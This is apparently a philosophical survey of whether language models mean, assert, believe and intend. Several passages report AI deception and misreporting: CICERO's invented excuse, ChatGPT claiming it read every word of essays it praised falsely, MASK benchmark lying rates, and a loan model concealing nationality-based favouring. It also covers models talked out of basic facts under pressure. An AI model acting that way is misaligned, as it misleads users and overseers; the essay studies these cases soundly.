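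Cappelen and Dever proposed, in earlier work, that reference needs no attitudes. On their view, a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information that came with the word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model received with that name, the view implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to assigning one source to each name, but it is weaker if the model handles different occurrences of the name differently, as it does with "racket".

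### Ants and photocopiers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain how people can learn so much from chatbot outputs if those outputs mean nothing. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita sees the trail and can't help reading it as English, but in doing so she is in effect pretending that an English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she gives it "ersatz meaning". Readers do the same with a chatbot's output, and they usually benefit from choosing the interpretation most likely to teach them something. If they ask whether any mammals can fly and the output mentions a bat, they take "bat" to mean the animal.

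But the ant's trail resembles English by luck, and Sita would learn nothing about any window from it. A chatbot's output depends on how millions of people have used "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on the same strings in English\* would produce the same outputs, so they conclude that the outputs aren't sensitive to meaning.

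A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the meaning Carson gave it, even though the photocopier would produce the same marks if the words meant something else. So a machine's insensitivity to meaning can't by itself make its output meaningless. The more important difference between a photocopier and a language model is that the photocopier reproduces sentences Carson intended, while the model can produce sentences nobody has intended.

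### Words that keep their public meaning

Stone and Stojnić begin with three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false even of people. Cappelen and Dever, who think ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, reject the third.

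Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake. She loses the point, because "rats" doesn't mean cats on this occasion even though she had cats in mind. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say she followed his instructions.

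On their account, which word someone has produced depends on which item she selected from her mental vocabulary and on the history that connects it with earlier speakers. The account can also explain why Sita's remark about the bat was false without appealing to her intention, because she selected the word for the animal. A wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand selects nothing and so produces no word. A language model selects items that it acquired from people's writing, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that it produces English words with their ordinary meanings. They compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

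Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the doctor and the quiz contestant did have intentions. The doctor meant to write those words with their usual meaning, though for a different reader, and the contestant at least meant to speak English. These cases show that a sentence's meaning can differ from what the speaker had in mind, but not that a sentence could have a meaning if the speaker had nothing in mind. To show that, Stone and Stojnić rely on their account of how people and models select words, and on the comparison with chess.

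Pronouns also pose a difficulty, because what "she" refers to changes from one occasion to the next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." They think only a speaker's intention could settle who was wearing whose glasses. Stone and Stojnić hold that rules of the language settle such questions, and they cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker obviously means Thatcher, yet the sentence sounds wrong to people, as if "her" had to refer to Reagan. A rule does seem to override the speaker's intention here, but this doesn't show that rules settle what every pronoun refers to. The sentence about the glasses still seems open until someone says more.

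They use the same approach against the argument that ChatGPT must have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They say that if a friend wrote that description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and got the facts wrong, the description would still be about Robespierre. If they are right, the name is not evidence that ChatGPT has intentions.

### Whether the chatbot asserted it

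Stone and Stojnić separate what a sentence means from whether the chatbot asserted or meant it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word", and it praised lines she had never written. We can call these sentences false only if they have their ordinary meanings, but we don't have to suppose that ChatGPT intended to tell her anything.

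Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that machines can't yet assert, but unlike Baker they don't rest the case on intention. They say that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models with only the first stage of training fail the first requirement. Models further trained to give correct answers may meet it, but fail the second. It isn't clear whether users who stop trusting an unreliable chatbot are sanctioning the chatbot or the company that runs it.

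They also point out that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. A German case shows that someone can be answerable for a machine's false statement whether or not the machine asserted or intended anything. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to cease and desist. The judgment was not yet final when *Liability for AI* (Eckert 2026) reported it.

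### Deception with and without intention

The computer scientist James Hendler reaches the same conclusion about lying as Baker. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You* quotes him as saying that a lie is something untrue that you say intentionally to make someone believe it, and that an AI system can't lie because it has no intentions. He adds that the answer depends on how one defines lying. Some philosophers define it as asserting what one does not believe, with or without an intent to deceive, but a machine that can't assert can't lie in that sense either.

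Researchers who want to measure deception often avoid the question. In their survey *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues defined deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They did not require the system to have beliefs or goals, though they thought there were good arguments that some systems have both. One of their examples was CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game *Diplomacy*. After a failure took it offline for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues called this a bald-faced lie and suggested it may have helped CICERO by making the player trust it more.

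Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based only on behaviour don't reliably separate deception from error. A program may regularly leave people with false beliefs because it has learned something wrong. Thormann instead uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", states that together tend to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. It must also be possible to change the system's behaviour by varying either one alone. A thermostat with an adjustable target has both, though it hasn't settled on doing anything, so this account distinguishes deception from error without requiring intention.

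Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do include intention in their definition of lying. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief, with the intent of causing someone to believe the statement. Their test has three stages:

1. They give the model a prompt that puts pressure on it to state something false, such as a request for a press statement that a true figure would spoil.
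2. They ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares them.

The test counts an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent neutral answer. It counts evasive answers and inconsistent neutral answers separately. Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the rate of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The test also measures accuracy, meaning whether the neutral answer is true, separately from honesty. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

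The scoring doesn't check for intent. Ren and colleagues say they accounted for it in the examples by choosing situations in which someone could plausibly use the output to deceive people. But the person who would use a false press statement may be the user who asked for it. A speechwriter who drafts a false claim for a minister is doing something wrong, but the minister is the one who tells it to the public. A contradiction therefore shows that the model's output conflicts with its neutral answers, but not who, if anyone, intended to deceive.

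A test for contradictions also misses misleading statements that aren't false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with such statements.

### One question about a swimming pool

In a hypothetical exchange, a customer asks a hotel's booking chatbot whether the pool is open. The pool is closed for repairs, but the chatbot, which the hotel has instructed to increase bookings, replies "Yes, the pool is open." The customer believes this and books a room. The table shows how three definitions apply to that reply and to two variations.

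| Reply to the customer | Intentionally causing a belief one thinks false | Systematically causing false beliefs for another outcome | Contradicting a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the pool is open"; to neutral questions, the model answers that it is closed | Only if the chatbot intended her to believe it | Yes, if such replies are regular and serve bookings | Yes |
| "Our guests love the pool"; to neutral questions, the model answers that it is closed | Only if the chatbot intended her to think it was open | Yes, on the same condition | No, because the reply is evasive |
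| "Yes, the pool is open"; to neutral questions, the model gives the same answer | No, this is a mistake | No, unless the push for bookings explains the mistake | No, but it is inaccurate |

If the customer had read about the repairs and ignored the chatbot, the first reply would still contradict the neutral answer, but it would have deceived nobody. The second definition can't be applied to a single reply because it requires a pattern. So headlines that a model "lied" in 40% of tests and that it "deceived" users may be about different things, and neither has to mean that the model intended anything.

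### What we can still say

Suppose a hotel's chatbot displayed the sentence "The pool is open" to a customer when the pool was closed. If the chatbot has no intentions, it did not lie to her, promise her a swim or mean to reassure her. But it did mislead her, since people can mislead others, as they can offend them, without meaning to. We can also say that the hotel gave her false information through its chatbot. The chatbot said the pool was open in the sense in which a stopped clock says ten past four.

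If Stone and Stojnić are right, "The pool is open" was a meaningful English sentence and was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say it was false only on the meaning the customer gave it, though she would still arrive to find the pool closed.

A machine that can't assert anything could still have beliefs. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided that this fits its answers to related questions, so they don't need to show that the model sincerely asserted anything. An interpretationist can treat a model's sentences as behaviour, like a chess program's moves, and ask which beliefs best predict them. Even ersatz meanings might be enough for this, if the meanings readers give to one set of outputs help them predict the next.

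The MASK results also bear on Williams's claim that a believer must be able to misstate its belief deliberately. Unlike his machine, a language model can give one answer under pressure and another to neutral questions without having broken down. If Williams is right, though, these contradictions can't establish belief without evidence of intention. If he is wrong, a model's consistent answers to neutral questions may be evidence of belief even though it has never asserted anything.

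## Do language models have states that work like beliefs?

Someone who believes a bridge is unsafe will say so when asked, take another road, and refuse to bet that the bridge will last the winter. If a language model has beliefs, each belief should likewise help us predict many different things the model does, not just its answers to one neutral question. Smolin and Wilder tested whether this is true of nine models.

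### One number for sixteen answers

They gave each model 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the social-science cases, it read about an experiment and judged whether the first of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

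Smolin and Wilder prompted the model for sixteen outputs about each case. Three were judgements of how likely something was: a number between 0 and 1, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came without further instructions, and the other twelve presented four trade-offs in three ways each. For example, they presented one trade-off as an instruction to screen anyone whose chance of having the disease was at least 20%, as a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, and as a statement that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three if the chance is above 20%, and no if it is below.

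They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen outputs for a case, and read it as the model's degree of belief. They linked *z* to each yes-or-no decision with this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is one half. The numbers α and β describe how the model handles that particular question, and Smolin and Wilder estimated them from other cases. They required β to be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −α/β.

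Suppose that for the 20% instruction a model has α = 4.16 and β = 3 (invented figures). Its tipping point is then *z* = 0.2, as instructed. For a patient with *z* = 0.3, logit(*z*) is about −0.85, so the right-hand side is 4.16 − 2.54 = 1.62, and the model recommends screening about 83% of the time. For a patient with *z* = 0.1, it does so about 8% of the time. A model with α = 1.39 and β = 1 has the same tipping point, but its decisions depend much less strongly on its degree of belief, so it recommends screening for these patients about 63% and 31% of the time.

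To check whether *z* predicted anything new, Smolin and Wilder estimated it from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. These models also tended to need a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, a difference that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

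Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three subjects and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three ways of presenting the trade-offs. The strongest models' outputs remained predictable in both tests. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive success of using all the other outputs. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

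A kidney-risk calculator with sixteen ways of displaying its result would also pass this test, and few people would say it believes anything about the patient. The result is interesting because nobody built the language models to turn one stored number into sixteen outputs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also studied only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers, and they don't claim that models form or revise beliefs as people do.

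The experiment also provides less evidence about desires than about beliefs. Twelve of the thirteen decisions came with a rule or a set of costs, so Smolin and Wilder supplied most of what the model was supposed to aim for. A model could pass by estimating how likely the disease was and applying the rule it was given, without being settled on getting the patient screened.

### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

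In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs that models would keep under pressure. They chose five claims that most people would be unlikely to reconsider: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that the Moon landings were real, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

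In each conversation they asserted the opposite claim and, after the model rejected it, pressured the model without offering any evidence about the claim. They said the model was only repeating its training data, asked it to trust them as a friend, used its own concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. A model failed if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in any of five runs.

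All the earlier models failed, usually within three to eight turns. Some later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship, but Sokol and colleagues still got each model to give in. A typical successful argument was that a model can't independently check its training, so it can't justify rejecting any particular claim.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that these five claims did not function as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They don't report how often the models gave in, and they didn't try the same arguments on people or on less important claims. So we can't tell whether the models gave up arithmetic less readily than, say, the date of a minor battle. Giving in also doesn't always mean losing a belief. A philosophy student may admit in a seminar that she can't prove there is a door in the room, but still believe it is there and use it when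 she leaves.

We could test whether a model is like the student by looking at what it does after giving in. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, then described a sun circling overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues note that it may only have been working out what would follow if the Earth were flat. Asking the same model, later in the conversation, to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney would reveal more. If it planned the route for a globe, its agreement would have changed very little.

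### Gemini as Qwen

The prompt that begins a conversation can also change what a model seems to believe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity without convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen or prompts close to jailbreaks. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, it gave up the role more easily. They think the plain statement really changed Gemini's belief about which model it was.

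That is plausible, because a model can't check its identity by looking at itself, and what its operator tells it may be its best evidence. But the difference in behaviour could also come from following two different instructions. "Pretend to be Qwen" is an instruction to give a performance that can end, while "You are Qwen" may look like an instruction to keep up the identity throughout.

This matters for the MASK test of lying, which assumes that the prompt pressuring the model to lie doesn't change what the model believes. If the prompt persuades the model of something false, the model is mistaken rather than lying when it repeats it. The model may also treat the prompt as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use, and the larger, newer models mostly said no. When asked who was most likely to have written one, Gemini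 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's way of ascribing beliefs but think it is harder to apply to language models than to animals, because we know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants. And if a chatbot contradicts itself, we may have no behavior other than its text to show which statement it believed.

### Looking inside the model

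One response is to look for beliefs in a model's internal activity, which researchers can record completely and alter at will. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: when we read the state off the model, it should mostly be correct on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
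- Coherence: it should be logically consistent, work for combinations of sentences, and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should use the state, in the way one uses a belief, to produce its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help explain why models succeed at so many tasks. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we must start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

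Each standard is too weak on its own. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that used a model's internal activity to distinguish true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

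Even a probe that handles negation might be detecting what most people in the West accept, because researchers can only check it against claims whose truth is well settled. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a representation is a belief, and not some other kind of state, because truth is its standard of correctness. A state that only tracks what people generally accept isn't mistaken when people are wrong, so it wouldn't count as a belief by this standard.

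Researchers can test whether a state meets the standard of use by changing it and seeing how the model responds. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and the model recommends holding a newspaper overhead instead, they have some evidence that the model was using that state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also report evidence against uniformity, since truth seems to correspond to different patterns of activity even for closely related kinds of sentence.

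Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that stable beliefs could be found in language models from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken that doubt somewhat for strong models making one-off decisions. Neither approach yet establishes how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, a question Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately left open.

### Recording the attitude as well as the content

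Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify attitudes as well as contents. Finding "the door is open" inside a program would not tell us whether the program believes that the door is open or has the goal of getting it open. Much current work looks for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But if the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition might be one the system has merely supposed to see what follows.

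Chalmers proposes a long-term project he calls thought logging, which would keep a running record of an AI system's most relevant attitudes. He compares it to a problem the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out everything a man called Karl believes, desires and means from a complete physical description of him. Davidson's version allowed only Karl's behaviour as evidence. Smolin and Wilder's method is closer to Davidson's version, and Herrmann and Levinstein's is closer to Lewis's.

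Chalmers thinks researchers can look for "generalized propositional attitudes" in machines before anyone settles whether machines have minds. These attitudes include the representations and goals of a thermostat, so an entry in a log of them won't by itself establish that the system has a belief in the ordinary sense.

### Whose belief it is

A log would also need to record who holds each belief. If Gemini believes it is Qwen in one conversation but not in thousands of others running on the same model, it seems wrong to say simply that Gemini believes it is Qwen. We could attribute the belief to that one conversation, or to the Qwen persona, which might reappear in other conversations.

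Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment that helps to decide whether the model or the conversation holds the beliefs. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases in each subject without committing to a number. For each case they collected five pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So two conversations that start with the same patient can end up with different degrees of belief about him. But outputs from one line of reasoning still helped somewhat to predict outputs from another, as we would expect if conversations on the same model share many beliefs.

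Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs from current judgements, which fits this result. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. A neural network would store a standing belief like this in its weights, the numbers set during training, while a current judgement would correspond to the network's current activity. It seems natural to ascribe the belief about Paris to the model, since every conversation uses the same weights, and to ascribe a judgement about one patient to the conversation in which the model reached it.

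It is harder to say whether a persona has beliefs. If each persona is a separate believer, a chatbot that plays a novelist's characters could contain many believers, most of whom would believe things only for the sake of a story. A persona seems a better candidate when it is stable enough to help us predict answers across many conversations, as a company's long-running assistant might be.

### Handling the verb "believe"

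None of this requires a model to understand the word "believe". A dog can expect food in its bowl without understanding belief reports, and a simple program could apply the rules for such reports without having beliefs. Researchers have tested how well language models handle belief reports, but the results are not evidence about whether the models have beliefs.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) examined how well models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. The version published in November 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In some questions, a user states a belief and asks whether he holds it. The correct answer to "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" is yes, although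 the capital is Canberra.

Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. They often corrected the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% for false beliefs, compared with 15.5% for older models. So the newer models can evidently distinguish what someone believes from what is true, at least when that person isn't the user.

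Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test on ten openly available models, including some from 2026, with 18 different expressions in place of "I believe". With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims than on true ones. When models checked the facts in their written reasoning, their accuracy on false claims was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% when they did not.

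Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check the facts. Average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". When they instead required the models to check, accuracy fell to 37.2%. They conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with deciding whether the claim is true. People might make the same mistake, since someone who asks "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital?" may well seem to want a correction. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

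In *OmniToM* (2026), a study of how models track what story characters believe, some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while she was away. The verb can also bias an answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open models, found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks…" than after "John looks in the…". This suggests that a system can reproduce some human judgements about belief by learning how people use a word, whether or not it has beliefs of its own.

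Davidson thought a believer must have the concept of a belief, so he might have given these results more weight. But even on his view, a mistake that a one-line instruction can largely prevent is poor evidence that a model lacks the concept.

### Two names for one haulage firm

A substitution test could examine either a model's grasp of belief reports or its own apparent beliefs. To test its grasp of reports, we could tell it that Jones is the Mad Strangler and that his neighbours don't know this. A model that understands the reports should infer that a neighbour who sat next to Jones sat next to the Mad Strangler, but not that a neighbour who believes Jones is harmless believes the Mad Strangler is harmless.

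In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test, but they examined models' internal representations of sentences instead of asking questions. They began with an artificial language of logical formulas in which each expression had the same value wherever it occurred. A model built like the early language model GPT-2 learned it so well that a probe could tell whether two new formulas were equivalent 98.8% of the time. When they made an expression's value depend on its surroundings, the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%. In English, they found little sign that the largest GPT-2 model or BERT, another early model, represented referential opacity. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the result is a poor guide to what models can do now.

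We could test a model's own apparent beliefs by giving it invented business records. In some, a haulage firm called Halden Freight keeps delivering late. In others, the holder of account 4471 always delivers on time. The account belongs to Halden Freight, but the records don't include this fact. We would then ask the model to estimate delays, choose a carrier for an urgent parcel, and accept or refuse bets, using the firm's name in some questions and the account number in others. Smolin and Wilder's method could show whether the model's answers fit one degree of belief about Halden Freight and a different one about the holder of account 4471.

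This would not violate Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, which requires the same belief about two sentences only when they have the same meaning. It would not show that the model had beliefs either, since the clinic's database also had two records for one man.

A more informative test would add the sentence "Account 4471 belongs to Halden Freight" and repeat all the questions. If the model combined the two delivery histories, a single degree of belief should now predict its answers under both names, including answers to kinds of question it had not been given before. The clinic's database needed a clerk to merge its records, although a programmer could write a rule that merged them whenever the database received such a sentence. That rule would have to cover every way of saying that two names belong to the same firm, whereas a model that passed the test would have inferred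 this from the sentence and used it in its decisions.

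## Do AI agents have states that work like intentions?

Suppose the model worked out that account 4471 belonged to Halden Freight and chose another carrier for the urgent parcel. The choice would be evidence of what the model believed about Halden Freight, but not evidence that it was settled on getting the parcel delivered. To learn whether it was, we would have to see what it did if the new carrier cancelled.

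Computer scientists have proposed several tests of this kind. We can apply them without first deciding whether a program is conscious or meets Baker's requirement that it be able to think "I shall do A".

### Choice with commitment

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's ideas about planning into a logic for artificial agents. The logic had to respect Bratman's points that people with an intention look for ways to carry it out, rule out conflicting options, and need not intend every side effect they expect. It also had to reflect that they track whether they are succeeding and try again if they fail.

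Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of belief and choice, using what they called a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, has chosen a future in which *p* becomes true, and will not give up that goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes doing the action by accident.

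This explains why a dental patient need not intend the pain she expects. If the dentist offers an injection that prevents it, she won't look for another way to be hurt, but if the filling falls out, she will want a new one. The carpenter who cut a triangle with equal sides is a harder case, because she will never believe she could have equal sides without equal angles. Cohen and Levesque represent contents by possible worlds, so on their account she is as committed to the angles as to the sides.

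"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) describes a robot whose owner asks for his last bottle of beer. The robot brings it towards him, then deliberately smashes it. It had been told to keep a commitment until the commitment was fulfilled or became impossible, and smashing the bottle made this one impossible. An agent that really intended to deliver the beer would have ruled out smashing the bottle, so checking that an agent gives up only when it can't succeed isn't enough to test for commitment.

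### A list of intentions

Programmers have used the same theory of planning to build belief-desire-intention programs. In a typical design, the program stores its beliefs in one place and the plans it has adopted in another. It repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, compares them with its goals, adopts a suitable plan from a library, and carries out the next step.

Such a program might control a door that should be shut at six. If its beliefs at six include "the door is open", it adopts the plan "shut the door by running the motor". If an engineer changes the belief to "the door is shut", the program drops the plan. If she deletes the plan instead, the program stops running the motor, at least until it next compares its goals with its beliefs, but it still stores the information that the door is open. In this program, the difference between believing and intending is a difference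 between two parts of its memory.

The program uses one list to keep track of the door and the other to decide what to do next. It would do so whatever the programmer had called the lists, so the labels alone prove nothing. Someone who thinks the program has no real beliefs or intentions can still agree that it has two kinds of state with different functions.

Most current AI agents run on language models, which don't keep a separate list of intentions. Instructions, observations and plans may all be part of the same text. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually take intention as a basic notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning. The paper therefore defines intention in a way that doesn't depend on finding such a list.

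### Burning down the garage

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To find out which result he intended, we ask whether he would still want to start the fire if he could have that result without it. Roughly, an agent that does *a* intends to cause an outcome *o* if there is another action *a*′ such that:

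value of *a* ≤ value of *a*′ with *o* guaranteed

The values are those the agent expects, given its beliefs and preferences. Suppose Bob values the insurance money at 50, the loss of the garage at −20, and the loss of Alice's car at −5 (invented figures). Burning the garage is then worth 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

- If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 50. That is more than 25, so he intends to get the money.
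- If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth −5. That is less than 25, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The result is the same for Strategic Bomber as for Bob. Strategic Bomber would still want to bomb the factory if the children were going to die anyway, so he does not intend their deaths.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. Under the full definition, the intended outcomes are those in a smallest set that would make another action just as good if they were guaranteed anyway. The charity also signs Alice up for its newsletter, but that isn't in the set because it plays no part in her decision.

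The definition also allows for an agent's ignorance. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a diagram of Louis's beliefs, the uncle and the pedestrian are separate people. Ward and colleagues can therefore say that Louis intended to kill his uncle, but not by running over the pedestrian.

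We can't usually read an AI system's preferences directly, so researchers have also proposed a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, one program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it still headed for the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route.

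Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped if the user had already said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", as we would expect of someone choosing a means to an end.

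Another of their tests shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. The same problem could arise whenever an experimenter guarantees an outcome by adding it to a prompt.

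A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, because it turns off the heating if someone warms the room with a fire. Ward and colleagues accept that their test may apply to a very broad range of systems, and say that the better we can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate the test is. The test is therefore more useful for finding out what an agent intends than whether something is an agent.

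It also reveals little about commitment. Ward and colleagues say they capture commitment because an agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, which settles its later decisions. But a chess program that calculates every move from scratch also follows a fixed rule, and it isn't sticking to a plan. Their formal definition covers only a single decision, so it is closer to Anscombe's "intention with which" someone acts than to a commitment today to do something tomorrow.

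### What a model is after

The experimenters gave GPT-4 the goal of getting the user to say "banana". A goal that nobody has written down is much harder to identify. As Smith and colleagues note, we can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but we have no such list for language models. Training reduces a model's errors, but that doesn't mean the model is trying to reduce them. Natural selection similarly favours animals that pass on their genes without giving them thoughts about genes.

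Conversation alone provides little evidence of a model's goals. If a man says he is going to mend the fence and then buys wood, we have a reason to believe him. A chatbot that writes "I'm going to help you finish this novel" may do nothing afterwards except reply to the next message.

Behaviour that looks purposeful may be a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, but then runs out and plays. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it kept whining at an owner who was plainly sceptical, that would suggest a habit.

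Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It could have planned this to conceal its reasons, but they think such narrow training more likely produced a reflex.

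They suggest studying agents that write software or use other tools, because what these agents do can conflict with what they say. However, behaviour outside a simple experiment usually has more possible explanations.

### List's test

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues more confidently that there are already "good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires". He uses "beliefs" to mean representations of how things are, and "desires" to mean representations of a target state or a ranking of such states. He thinks that describing a system only by its algorithms would leave out much of what it can do, just as describing people only by their neurons would leave out why they vote as they do.

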